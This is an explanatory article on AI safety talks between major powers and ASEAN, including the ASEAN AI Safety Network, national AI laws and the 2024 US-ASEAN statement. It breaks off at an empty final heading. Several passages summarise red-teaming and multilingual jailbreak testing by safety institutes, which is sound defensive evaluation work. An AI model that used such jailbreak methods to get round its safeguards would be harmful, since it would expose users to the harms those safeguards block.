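# AI safety talks between major powers and developing-country blocs

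## How a major power and a bloc hold talks on AI

Several large states now hold regular talks on artificial intelligence (AI) with regional organisations of mostly developing countries. The United States, China and Japan have all held such talks with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), each adding AI to existing summits and ministers' meetings. These meetings have produced joint statements on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, lists of training and research projects and, in China's case, new AI centres. Hardly any of this is legally binding on governments, and little of it deals with the dangers of the most capable AI systems.

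A bloc is a standing regional organisation of states that negotiates with outside powers as a group. Examples include the African Union and ASEAN, which has the fullest record of such talks on AI. ASEAN dates from 1967. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) lists its eleven members as Indonesia, the Philippines, Vietnam, Thailand, Myanmar, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos, Singapore, Timor-Leste and Brunei. Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. The label "developing-country bloc" fits ASEAN loosely, since Singapore is richer per head than most of the powers that negotiate with the group.

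### ASEAN and its dialogue partners

An outside state that wants regular formal meetings with ASEAN must become a dialogue partner, a status granted by the members' foreign ministers under Article 44 of the *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations*. China's foreign minister first attended an ASEAN ministers' meeting in July 1991, as a guest of the Malaysian government, and China became a full dialogue partner in July 1996, according to ASEAN's overview of the relationship (2025). The eleven current partners, named in the chair's statement on their July 2026 meetings (ASEAN, 2026), are Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

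The meetings follow a yearly cycle. In 2026 it began on 15 January, when ASEAN's digital ministers met their Japanese counterpart in Viet Nam (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting with Japan*, 2026). ASEAN's leaders held the first of their two annual summits on 8 May in Cebu, in the Philippines (ASEAN, chair's statement, 2026). On 22 and 23 July the foreign ministers met the eleven partners in Manila, one partner at a time. The leaders met in Manila in November for their second summit, where outside heads of government, including the Chinese premier Li Qiang, joined them for separate sessions. Between these meetings, senior officials, the diplomats and civil servants just below ministerial rank, prepare the texts.

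AI can come up at any of these levels, but above the digital ministers it shares the agenda with many other subjects. In the July 2026 statement, two of the 29 numbered paragraphs on the session with China mention AI. The others cover subjects from the South China Sea to landmines and maternal health.

Two ASEAN governments matter most to any given partner, and one of them is the chair, which runs the summits and represents ASEAN to outsiders. Under the charter, the chair rotates every year in the English alphabetical order of the members' names. The Philippines passed it to Singapore on 17 November 2026. Each chair picks a theme for its year, and partners draft their texts to fit it. For example, the preamble of the 2024 American statement on AI endorses Laos's theme, "Enhancing Connectivity and Resilience".

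The other is the country coordinator, the member that manages relations with one partner and co-chairs the meetings with it. In July 2026 Malaysia did this for China, Laos for Canada and Brunei for the European Union. Coordinators serve longer than chairs; Brunei had become coordinator for the European Union two years earlier. Digital ministers follow a separate timetable, so Viet Nam's minister for science and technology chaired the January 2026 meeting with Japan even though the Philippines chaired ASEAN that year.

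Under Article 20 of its charter, ASEAN's basic principle is to make decisions by consultation and consensus. In practice, a text goes forward once no member objects, so any of the eleven can delay it or ask for different wording. If consensus fails, the leaders may choose another way to decide that matter. A formula known as "ASEAN Minus X" lets some members go ahead without the others, but it applies only to carrying out economic commitments, and members need a consensus to use it. A joint statement with the United States therefore has to be acceptable to all twelve governments.

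### From a partner's proposal to a leaders' statement

The American statement on AI took the usual course, starting with a proposal from Washington. At the foreign ministers' session in July 2024, which Indonesia and the United States co-chaired, the ASEAN side "welcomed" a US proposal for a leaders' statement on "Promoting Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence", according to ASEAN's record. By then, the proposed statement already had a title and was intended for a summit.

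Senior officials do the detailed work. Those of ASEAN and the United States meet in a standing forum, the ASEAN-U.S. Dialogue. At its 36th round, in Washington on 24 May 2024, they reviewed the past year's cooperation and discussed ways to take it further (ASEAN, 2024). An earlier draft seen by Thai PBS World shows this work in more detail. It was the joint vision statement for a special summit in Washington in May 2022, and it ran to 27 paragraphs and 2,695 words. Senior officials had settled most of the bilateral matters, but the two sides had negotiated for some time over Myanmar, the South China Sea and Ukraine. The foreign ministers agreed on the text, and ASEAN's leaders went over it informally two days before the summit. Only the formal approval of both sides' leaders remained.

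ASEAN and the United States seem to have finished their AI statement before the summit where they adopted it. In Vientiane in October 2024, the Philippine president looked ahead to its adoption and used its full title, in remarks released by the Presidential Communications Office. The two sides adopted the statement on 11 October. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, spoke for the United States, according to the Vietnamese government's news portal (VGP, *ASEAN, U.S. adopt Statement on promoting safe, secure, and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, 2024).

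The final text, published by ASEAN (2024), has twenty numbered commitments, worded to leave every government wide discretion. The first covers AI governance and capacity building (training, funding, equipment or advice that helps a state develop, use or regulate AI), through "activities which may include" five listed items. Technology transfer is to be "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", the standard compromise between governments that want technology and one that will not promise to provide it. The text has no deadlines, no budget, and no procedure for checking whether governments carry out the commitments.

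Other proposals are accepted less readily. In July 2026 China asked ASEAN's foreign ministers to make 2027 a "Year of AI Cooperation" and to adopt an "AI+" action initiative at the November summit. The ministers "noted" both proposals, a less favorable word than the "welcomed" of two years before. The two sides did designate 2027 as the year of AI cooperation at the summit on 16 November, according to Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026). It is less clear whether ASEAN adopted the initiative. The summit documents that the newspaper named concern the partnership's fifth anniversary, energy and forestry. This is weak evidence that ASEAN turned the initiative down, because the list may be incomplete. Yicai's Chinese-language report, *李强出席第29次中国－东盟领导人会议* (2026), gives the same three subjects followed by the Chinese equivalent of "etc." Li still offered ASEAN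 "AI plus" cooperation at the meeting.

In each of these cases the outside power made the proposal, as Japan did with its digital work plan in January 2026. India had four written proposals under consultation with ASEAN in July 2024, including one for a dialogue on cyber policy. ASEAN also makes requests. In 2024 it asked Britain to help it develop a framework for the creative economy. But on AI, the partner tends to take the initiative and often provides the money. China pays 10 million US dollars a year into a fund for joint projects of all kinds, and a Canadian trust fund finances a project with ASEAN on "Responsible AI Governance".

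### What official texts mean by safety

AI safety in the strict sense means preventing serious harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of AI systems, or by loss of human control over them. Misuse includes a criminal group using a model to help break into a hospital's computers. A malfunction could cause a system to cut the power to a city. Loss of control would mean an AI system pursuing a goal by means that its operators did not intend and cannot stop. Much of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because more capable systems can do more harm in any of these ways.

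Official texts use "safety" much more broadly than this. Under the heading of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, ASEAN and the United States promised in 2024 to promote respect for copyright, address disinformation, protect personal data and shield people from discrimination. When they pledged to strengthen the safety of AI systems themselves, the first document they cited was ASEAN's Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, so they did not clearly separate safety from ethics. The foreign ministers' record of July 2024 mentions "safe, secure, and trustworthy artificial intelligence" in the same sentence as undersea cables, cloud computing and online scams.

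Japan and ASEAN used the same phrase in the title of their ministers' joint statement of January 2026. The work plan Japan presented at the same meeting covered language models, training people, cybersecurity and mobile-network equipment. China treats AI mostly as an economic subject. In *Remarks by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the 29th China-ASEAN Summit*, Li (2026) mentioned AI alongside the digital and green economy, in a passage that otherwise gave figures for trade and investment.

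There are decent reasons to use "safety" in a broad sense. Disinformation and fraud do damage now, and in July 2026 the ministers of ASEAN and China recorded "escalating threats posed by cybercrime and online scams". A government facing these threats may well rank them above a danger it has not yet met. But the broad sense makes a statement's title a poor guide to its contents. The 2024 text comes closest to the strict sense in its reference to the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for companies that develop advanced AI, and in its promise to explore public education about the risks of misuse. It does not mention loss of human control or the testing of frontier models.

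### Official and unofficial talks

In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, the participants speak for their governments. They commit those governments politically, if not legally, and they keep to their instructions. One example is the fifth U.S.-ASEAN Cyber Policy Dialogue, which the United States and Cambodia co-chaired in Singapore on 17 October 2024. According to the co-chairs' statement from ASEAN (2024), the participants reaffirmed the AI statement that the leaders had adopted six days earlier.

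Unofficial talks take two forms. Track 2 brings together experts who have no mandate. In Track 1.5, officials join the experts but attend in a private capacity. ASEAN has long allowed for this kind of contact. An annex to its charter lists the ASEAN-ISIS network, a group of institutes for strategic and international studies, as an associated body. ASEAN and India also have a network of think tanks, which their foreign ministers described in 2024 as a platform for "policy makers and scholars". That sounds like Track 1.5, though it depends on whether the policy makers attend in a private capacity.

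Experts in Track 2 meetings can discuss subjects that no government is ready to raise, and they can disagree openly without causing a diplomatic incident. But nobody has to act on their conclusions, and a paper from these meetings has no official standing until a government adopts its ideas and brings them into Track 1.

### Five kinds of output

Talks can leave behind five kinds of result, which differ mainly in how much they oblige anyone to do.

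| Output | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A joint text of aims, without legal force | The US-ASEAN leaders' statement on AI of October 2024 |
| Work plan | A list of agreed activities for a set period, usually without legal force | The ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026 |
| Institution | A body with continuing tasks | The AI Application Cooperation Centre of ASEAN and China |
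| Joint technical work | Specialists from both sides build or test something together, such as an AI model | The cooperation on developing large language models in Japan's 2026 plan, so far an intention |
| Binding obligation | A duty under international law | The upgraded China-ASEAN free trade protocol, with effect from 1 December 2026 |

Work plans need some care, because the parties tend to report how much of a plan they have completed. In July 2024 ASEAN and the United States reported completing 98.37 percent of their general plan of action for 2021–2025, which had more than a year left to run. ASEAN and India claimed 100 percent for theirs because they had "addressed" every measure. Such figures count activities, and a single workshop may be enough to mark a measure as complete.

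An institution can be named well before it has staff and a budget. In July 2026 the ministers of ASEAN and China noted that two AI centres now existed and looked forward to two more bodies within the year, an AI industry innovation centre and a digital economy academy. Judging by their names, all four are for putting AI to use. In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders agreed to create a voluntary safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE, but it is the bloc's own project rather than a joint one with China.

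Joint technical work can also serve different purposes. Helping a country build a language model in its own language is useful to that country, but it does little to show whether a frontier model is dangerous. Specialists from both sides would have to run the same tests on the same model and compare results to find that out.

The table includes the free trade protocol, which is not about AI safety, because it shows that the last row is achievable. The charter allows ASEAN to conclude agreements with outside states. ASEAN and China signed the protocol, which includes provisions on the digital economy, on 28 October 2025 and set it to take effect thirteen months later. A bloc that decides by consensus can therefore accept legal duties towards a major power, at least on trade.

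## ASEAN's own AI rules and its AI Safety Network

ASEAN's members have accepted no comparable legal duties on AI safety, even towards one another. Since 2024 the bloc has adopted two guides and a roadmap, set up a working group of officials and agreed to create a regional safety network. All of these are voluntary, but outside powers still need to know the texts because ASEAN expects partners to build on them.

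### Two guides, a roadmap and a working group

ASEAN adopted its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The bloc's secretary-general called it a "baseline standard" that balances the economic benefits of AI against its risks (Kao, 2025, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). The guide is mainly for companies and other organisations that develop or use AI commercially, and it does not cover military uses. Its seven principles are transparency, fairness, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy, accountability, and robustness.

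To put these into practice, an organisation should assign responsibility for AI internally, decide how much human involvement each system needs, manage its data and models, and explain its use of AI to the people affected. It decides the level of human involvement by assessing how likely a wrong decision is to harm someone, and how badly. A tool that recommends shoes can run without supervision, while a tool that suggests a diagnosis should leave the decision to a doctor. Between these extremes, a person monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong.

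ASEAN deliberately made its AI guidelines voluntary. Reuters reported in October 2023 that ASEAN had sent a draft to technology companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, the draft had no category of unacceptable uses. ASEAN also asked companies to take cultural differences between countries into account. European officials had been touring Asia to argue for binding rules like their own.

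In January 2025 the digital ministers approved an expanded guide on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It is more for governments than for companies. The risks it covers include false answers, deepfakes, fraud, leaks of private data, copyright infringement and bias. Its recommendations come under the same nine headings that Singapore used in its own generative AI framework a year earlier. Three of them are close to AI safety in the strict sense: incident reporting, testing and assurance, and research on safety and alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend). Governments can adopt the guide without testing any models.

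The ministers approved the Responsible AI Roadmap at the same time. It covers 2025 to 2030 and is also meant for member governments to use in turning the principles into national policy. Kao described the guide and the roadmap as "practical tools" for doing so. Neither requires a member to pass a law by a certain date.

The Working Group on AI Governance continues this work and reports to the digital senior officials, who prepare the digital ministers' meetings. ASEAN's *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024) gives the group's purpose as addressing AI governance, including that of generative AI, and fostering "safe, responsible and ethical use". The statement came from ASEAN's science ministers, who also work on AI. They launched their own AI training programme for 2024–2025 and had a discussion paper on generative AI under way.

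The working group gained some standing in January 2026, when the digital ministers adopted ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration (6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting) including Artificial Intelligence commitments*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, the ministers want the group to lead policy harmonisation and collective safety efforts. This role makes the group the natural counterpart for an outside power that wants to discuss AI safety with ASEAN as a whole. It can prepare common positions but cannot make members adopt them.

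### National laws differ widely

Harmonisation will be hard because members have begun to take different approaches. Vietnam has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its National Assembly passed a dedicated AI law on 10 December 2025, the first in Southeast Asia, and most of it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers of high-risk systems must assess whether the systems meet the law's requirements before putting them into use, and providers and users have duties when a serious incident occurs. People must also be able to tell when certain content comes from AI. The law also covers foreign companies active in Vietnam. Systems already running when it took effect generally have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance. It is therefore too early to judge how strictly Vietnam will enforce the law.

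Singapore has no general AI law. It relies on voluntary frameworks, including one for AI agents added in January 2026, and on a free testing toolkit called AI Verify. It does have laws against particular harms, such as a 2024 ban on deepfakes of candidates during elections. Malaysia, which proposed the regional safety network, was drafting an AI bill in 2025, and Thailand consulted the public on draft AI legislation the same year. Several poorer ASEAN members had no AI law and few officials to write one.

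A company can therefore have legal duties for a high-risk system in Vietnam but only voluntary guidance to follow in Singapore. ASEAN also has no common AI law for an outside power to align with, and a joint text can contain few commitments that all eleven governments could enforce at home. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) profiles each country separately, which suits a region whose rules are mostly national.

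ASEAN can agree on binding digital rules when trade is at stake. In November 2026, after several years of negotiation, its members signed the legally binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement (CNA, *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact*, 2026). It covers data flows, electronic payments, online safety and many other areas. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the pact reflected the members' differing readiness. On AI, however, the leaders' summary of May 2026 refers only to "cooperation on emerging technologies", not to a duty to make AI systems safe.

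### What the leaders agreed on ASEAN AI SAFE

The safety network began as a Malaysian project. The digital ministers endorsed it in Bangkok in January 2025, and Malaysia's Ministry of Digital then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). MyDIGITAL is the state corporation that hosted this work. As ASEAN's chair that year, Malaysia made the network one of its "Priority Economic Deliverables", the economic results a chair hopes to achieve. The leaders adopted the declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. In its opening lines, they reaffirm a shared interest in AI's "significant potential" and in "mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025).

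The network's mandate is to help existing bodies, above all the digital senior officials and the Working Group on AI Governance. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, written for civil society groups, lists its main functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, bringing disciplines together and supporting national and regional safeguards. The network may well promote research on testing, but nothing in this list gives it the power to demand access to a model, inspect a company or require a government to report an incident. Safety again has a broad meaning here, as the risks that CADE draws from the declaration are misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity.

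Kao put the purpose in stronger terms in July 2026, when he told a meeting in Shanghai that there was a consensus, despite differing national interests, that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". That is closer to a concern about loss of control than anything in the 2024 US-ASEAN statement. But it was a line in a speech, and none of the network's known functions would put it into effect.

Membership is open to every ASEAN state, and participation is voluntary and non-binding. It is slightly unclear whether Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN at the same summit, is included. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists only the ten older members as implementers. This may just reflect the timing, since Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said two days later that the network would bring together all member states (Engku Ab Latif, 2025,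 *ASEAN AI Safety Network Regional HQ To Be Established In Kuala Lumpur*).

The most important gap in the declaration is funding. The leaders left the digital ministers to work out a "sustainable funding model" (CADE's words) and an operating framework, and asked Malaysia to submit a formal proposal. A secretariat without a regular budget depends on its host, voluntary contributions or outside partners, and whoever pays for its projects will have some say in what they cover.

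Malaysia offered a permanent secretariat. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) adds that a governing council of ASEAN senior officials would set the network's direction. If the council decides by consensus, as other ASEAN bodies do, a single government could keep an unwelcome subject off the programme.

The declaration names "ASEAN Dialogue and Development Partners" among those the network should work with, and MyDIGITAL expects them to help with training, knowledge exchange and research. Japan has offered to work with the network. The declaration's wording does not favour any partner, so the United States and China could both take part, and ASEAN could use the network to deal with several powers on AI safety.

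The same list includes civil society, alongside universities and industry. CADE concludes that the declaration makes such groups part of the network's governance. That conclusion seems too strong, because the passage CADE quotes says only that collaboration should include them, which is weaker than giving them a seat on the council or a right to see documents. Their role will depend largely on the rules that the ministers adopt and on whether organisations critical of a member government can take part.

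### A launch date that moved

Some accounts date the network from the leaders' declaration on creating it. ASEAN officials have described its formal establishment as a separate step, and the expected date for that step has been pushed back.

In August 2025, two months before the summit, Kao expected the network to be formally established by early 2026, according to Malay Mail's *Asean set to adopt AI safety network at 47th summit in 2026* (2025). In October Gobind said that the headquarters would open in Kuala Lumpur early in 2026. In December the US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in the region, gave the same date, but said the digital ministers would first have to endorse the detailed proposal that Malaysia would present to them in January.

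The ministers met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026. Afterwards Gobind announced that they had endorsed the leaders' existing declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). He gave no opening date and did not mention a budget or an operating plan, though the ministers may have approved both. At the same meeting, according to CAND's *Vietnam pledges continued active, responsible role in ASEAN digital cooperation*, Vietnam's prime minister called for "gradually effective operation" of the network, so nobody seems to have expected it to open at full capacity.

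By May 2026, ASEAN's leaders were focused on putting AI to use. In the economic part of their summit statement, they welcomed a Philippine proposal for an AI hub for small businesses and looked forward to a regional AI summit in September. They did not mention the safety network in that part. On 18 July, nine months after the declaration, the network still did not formally exist. The secretary-general said that day in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (Kao, 2026) that it "will be formally established within this year".

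No one appears to have publicly announced the network's opening by early December 2026, so it was probably not yet operating. Officials in Kuala Lumpur could have begun preparatory work without announcing it, and a launch in the last weeks of the year remained possible.

ASEAN often works at this pace. In October 2024 it launched a regional computer emergency response team, which helps members share information about cyberattacks. In May 2026 ASEAN leaders were still welcoming "progress in operationalising" the team. It had a clearer task than the AI network and a longer history of cooperation behind it, so a year's delay to the network does not by itself show that members have lost interest.

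### What Singapore can already do

Singapore, by contrast, has a body that tests models. In May 2024 its government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI safety institute. The government had set up the centre in 2022 with 50 million Singapore dollars, so the institute started with researchers and a budget, and it did not need ten other governments to agree. It can find out how a model behaves, but it does not license models or order companies to withdraw them.

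Singapore has also involved its neighbours in testing. In November and December 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, ran a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Participants came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. In Singapore, 54 specialists took part, many from fields such as linguistics and sociology, and more than 300 people joined online. They tested Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which a Singaporean state programme built for Southeast Asian languages.

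The participants looked for cultural bias by asking the kind of questions an ordinary user might ask. They wrote in English and in languages of their own countries, such as Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, and tried to get the models to produce stereotypes about gender, religion, ethnicity or social class. In their February 2025 evaluation report, the organisers recorded more successful attempts in the regional languages than in English. This shows that testing only in English misses problems that matter to users in the region, but it does not prove that the models were worse in the regional languages, because the count also depends on how often people tried.

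The exercise is the best example so far of people from several ASEAN states examining the same models together. Five of the eleven members took part. But it examined stereotypes and did not show whether any of the four models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or could escape its operators' control.

Singapore's work with other countries' institutes has come closer to addressing such questions. Singapore was the only ASEAN member among the founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. In December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its institutes do joint technical work, running the same tests and comparing results.

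For the opening meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and how often it added false details when answering from a given text. Singapore and Japan led a larger exercise in early 2025. The institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Human reviewers and another AI model both graded the answers.

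The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. Agreement between the AI grader and the human reviewers also varied by language, so a government that relied on automatic grading could think a model safer in its own language than it is. Malay was the only Southeast Asian language in the test, so the test showed little about how the two models would behave in the languages of most people in the region.

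In mid-2025 the institutes moved on to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers or email. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. They used both open models and models that only their developers can run. They mainly wanted to work out how to test agents, for instance how to tell an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that fails at it. The results are therefore of limited use for judging the particular models, which are also well behind the frontier of late 2026.

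Few other ASEAN members could do this work alone, but all of them can use a new shared computing facility, which the bloc's leaders welcomed in May 2026. Its capacity is 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 million billion calculations a second. That is roughly equivalent to anything from a handful to somewhat over a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the calculations. Researchers could use it to test smaller open models in Khmer or Lao, but to test the most capable models they would still need access from the companies that own them.

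### Is the network only symbolic?

A critic could reasonably call ASEAN AI SAFE symbolic, since the network has no powers over companies or governments and no publicly known budget, and it missed its first opening date. Malaysia's government, which proposed the network, counted it as an economic achievement. The critic could add that the declaration lets eleven governments claim progress on safety while competing for AI investment, and that none would have to change anything if the network never opened.

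Its sponsors have reasons for starting with a voluntary body. Gobind said in July 2025 that Malaysia preferred "enduring frameworks" to "dictating fixed solutions", New Malaysia Times reported. MyDIGITAL points to the members' different stages of development. Binding duties acceptable to all of them would probably be very weak or take years to negotiate, while a voluntary body can begin with the governments that are ready. Adrian Marcellus, the head of MyDIGITAL, also hoped that pooling the members' strengths would win them a "better voice on the global stage", according to GovInsider's *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*. That hope is reasonable, because Laos or Cambodia has little chance of getting a frontier developer's attention alone, and a joint request from a market of almost 700 million people would be harder to ignore.

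This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the network doing something. AI safety institutes have produced shared tests through voluntary cooperation because they had staff who could run them. ASEAN AI SAFE would need such staff too, or would need to borrow them from Singapore. A modest but useful first project would be to repeat the multilingual test in Thai, Vietnamese, Filipino and Burmese, publish the results, and train officials from other members in the process. This would require funding but no treaty.

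Singapore chairs ASEAN from 1 January 2027 and is the member best placed to start such a project. It has been active on AI safety in wider forums. A scientists' meeting there produced the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of safety research priorities. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution for AI risks (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). Yet the plans for its ASEAN year that its digital minister, Josephine Teo, set out in June centre on shared AI tools for companies and easier movement of data across borders rather than safety (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026).

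## The United States and ASEAN, from the 2024 safety statement to the 2026 Manila summit

The American and Singaporean AI safety institutes have tested models together, but the US government has dealt with ASEAN as a whole mainly through summits and joint statements. In October 2024, the United States and ASEAN agreed on a statement about "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Over the next two years, American officials turned from shared principles to chips, cloud services and investment. When President Donald Trump met ASEAN's leaders in Manila in November 2026, his host singled out one result, a set of principles on online scams.

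### Twenty commitments, two of them on safety

Each of the twenty commitments in the 2024 statement opens with a verb in capital letters, and the verb affects how much a government has to do. A government can "affirm" the importance of something and do nothing further. To "collaborate" on it, officials at least have to meet, and to "strengthen" or "promote" it, they have to change something. The table sorts the commitments in ASEAN's text of the statement by verb and main subject.

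| Main subject | Affirm or highlight | Explore | Cooperate, collaborate, partner or work together | Strengthen, promote or otherwise bring about a change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of AI systems and their misuse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AI governance and common standards | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Skills, research and wider access | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Rights and responsible use | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
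| Cybersecurity and digital infrastructure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 20 |

Only two of the twenty commitments are mainly about the safety of AI systems or their misuse. Several cover more than one subject, so a broader count could reach four by including the one on common standards for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and the one on protecting people from "misuse, or other harm". Eight cover skills, research and wider access. For example, the leaders promised to help close "AI divides" between and within countries and to prepare young people, women and rural populations to use AI.

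The leaders promised to "strengthen" the safety of AI systems, but the only methods they named were secure information networks and closer work on cybersecurity. Those methods protect an AI system from intruders but do not show how it will respond when a user asks for help with a crime. On misuse, they promised only to "explore initiatives" for public education. None of the twenty commitments calls for testing any model.

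The leaders qualified other commitments too. In addition to saying that activities "may include" five items and that technology transfer would be "voluntary", they agreed to work on AI research through the "exploration" of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. They also agreed to "encourage" private companies to spread their training programmes fairly across Southeast Asia. The nineteenth commitment, to include AI in exchange programmes that train officials and small businesses, is probably the easiest to check because anyone can look up whether such a course exists, though a single course would meet it.

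Loose wording made it easier for the very different governments of the United States and ASEAN's then ten members to agree. Vietnam and Laos, both one-party states, accepted a "rights-respecting" vision for cyberspace and two other commitments that mention human rights. They might well have refused if the text had allowed anyone to monitor their compliance.

The commitment to strengthen safety also cites five documents. ASEAN's guide on AI ethics, its digital masterplan, a UN General Assembly resolution and the Hiroshima code for companies are all non-binding. The fifth, an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, legally required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the US government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 101 days after the leaders adopted the statement. The commitment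 survived because the leaders had described it only as "complementary with" such national efforts.

The third commitment is the most specific because it refers to ASEAN projects that already existed or were under way: the Responsible AI Roadmap, the Working Group on AI Governance, a discussion paper on generative AI and the negotiations for a digital economy agreement. At least three have moved forward. ASEAN has since approved the roadmap and signed the digital economy agreement. US officials and the US-ASEAN Business Council discussed AI with the working group, according to the chair's statement on the October 2025 summit (ASEAN, 2025). The United States therefore gained the most from the statement where it supported work ASEAN was already doing.

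### Did US aid pay for the roadmap?

American aid paid for at least part of the work behind ASEAN's AI roadmap. The roadmap started from *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia*, a research brief by Gonzalez, Kaul and colleagues on how the region's economies were approaching responsible AI and how they could measure their progress. The brief credits an 18-month joint effort by the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), then the US government's main aid agency; DAI, an American development contractor; the consultancy Access Partnership, which wrote the text; and the ASEAN Secretariat. They intended the brief as "a first step" towards a roadmap for the whole bloc.

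The roadmap (ASEAN, 2025) treats the brief as an earlier stage of the same project and builds on its overview and benchmarks. In October 2024, US and ASEAN leaders welcomed US support for "developing" the roadmap, according to the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2024). The chair's statement a year later described the roadmap as "US-led". American officials also supported the discussion paper on generative AI. US money therefore very likely paid for the early stages of the roadmap, but it is less clear how much of the final drafting it covered.

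ASEAN's ministers approved the roadmap a few days before Trump took office, so the closure of USAID in July 2025 came too late to stop it. The closure could still affect what governments did with the roadmap, because in 2024 the United States and ASEAN had promised to cooperate on "implementation initiatives" as well as on the text.

The Trump administration's cuts included a USAID project on internet access and digital policy in the Philippines, which involved some work on AI, according to *Codeveloping the Model* (Cory, 2025), a commentary for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank. Cory also lists a joint programme with Singapore that had run courses for Southeast Asian countries since 2012, some of them on digital policy. The administration kept the ASEAN-U.S. Partnership Program, which Cory calls the only remaining US programme focused on ASEAN. It runs from March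 2024 to March 2029, and its seven priorities include AI, minerals, undersea cables and online scams, according to the ASEAN Secretariat's *Overview of ASEAN-United States Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026).

Three older USAID programmes for ASEAN have also ended. At least two had finished by October 2024, under Biden, so USAID's closure does not explain all of these endings. Judging by Cory's examples, the cuts hit training in individual countries harder than policy work with the bloc. That matters because training officials and workers was one of the more practical parts of the 2024 statement.

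### AI under the heading of prosperity

Trump attended the next ASEAN-US summit in person, in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Biden had sent his secretary of state the year before. The leaders adopted a joint vision statement (ASEAN, 2025) that groups their cooperation under the headings "safer", "stronger" and "more prosperous". They listed artificial intelligence under "more prosperous", along with critical minerals, supply chains, transport and many other topics. The "safer" list, which includes online scams, cybersecurity, public health and unexploded ordnance, does not name AI, though its entry for "information and communications technology" could cover AI if read very broadly.

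The change also shows in how the leaders later cited their 2024 statement, in which they had expressed a shared interest in unlocking AI's potential "while also mitigating its risks". When they recalled that sentence in the chair's statement of October 2025, they omitted the risks.

This is limited evidence of a change, because the chair's statement of 2024, issued under Biden, also summarized the AI statement without mentioning risks. The annual priorities for digital cooperation are no clearer. AI was one of seven priorities in 2024, and the leaders did not include it when they listed those for 2025. But ministers had adopted the 2025 list on 17 January, three days before Trump took office, and the ASEAN Secretariat describes it as a continuation of the earlier one. The 2024 AI statement was itself largely about spreading the benefits of AI. By October 2025 the leaders had dropped most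 of its language about AI safety and rights, but their interest in AI as a source of growth was much the same.

The vision statement ends by instructing ministers to prepare "a comprehensive work plan and concrete actions". Preparing the plan took more than a year. The previous plan of action expired at the end of 2025, and in July 2026 the foreign ministers were still looking forward to its replacement, according to the ASEAN chair's statement. In the meantime, the two sides relied on narrower plans for digital policy, energy and crime. Their only clear reference to AI that month was to American briefings for space, farming and fishing agencies on satellite data and AI that analyses maps and images. These briefings are useful but have little to do with AI safety.

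### The Singapore roundtable and the American offer

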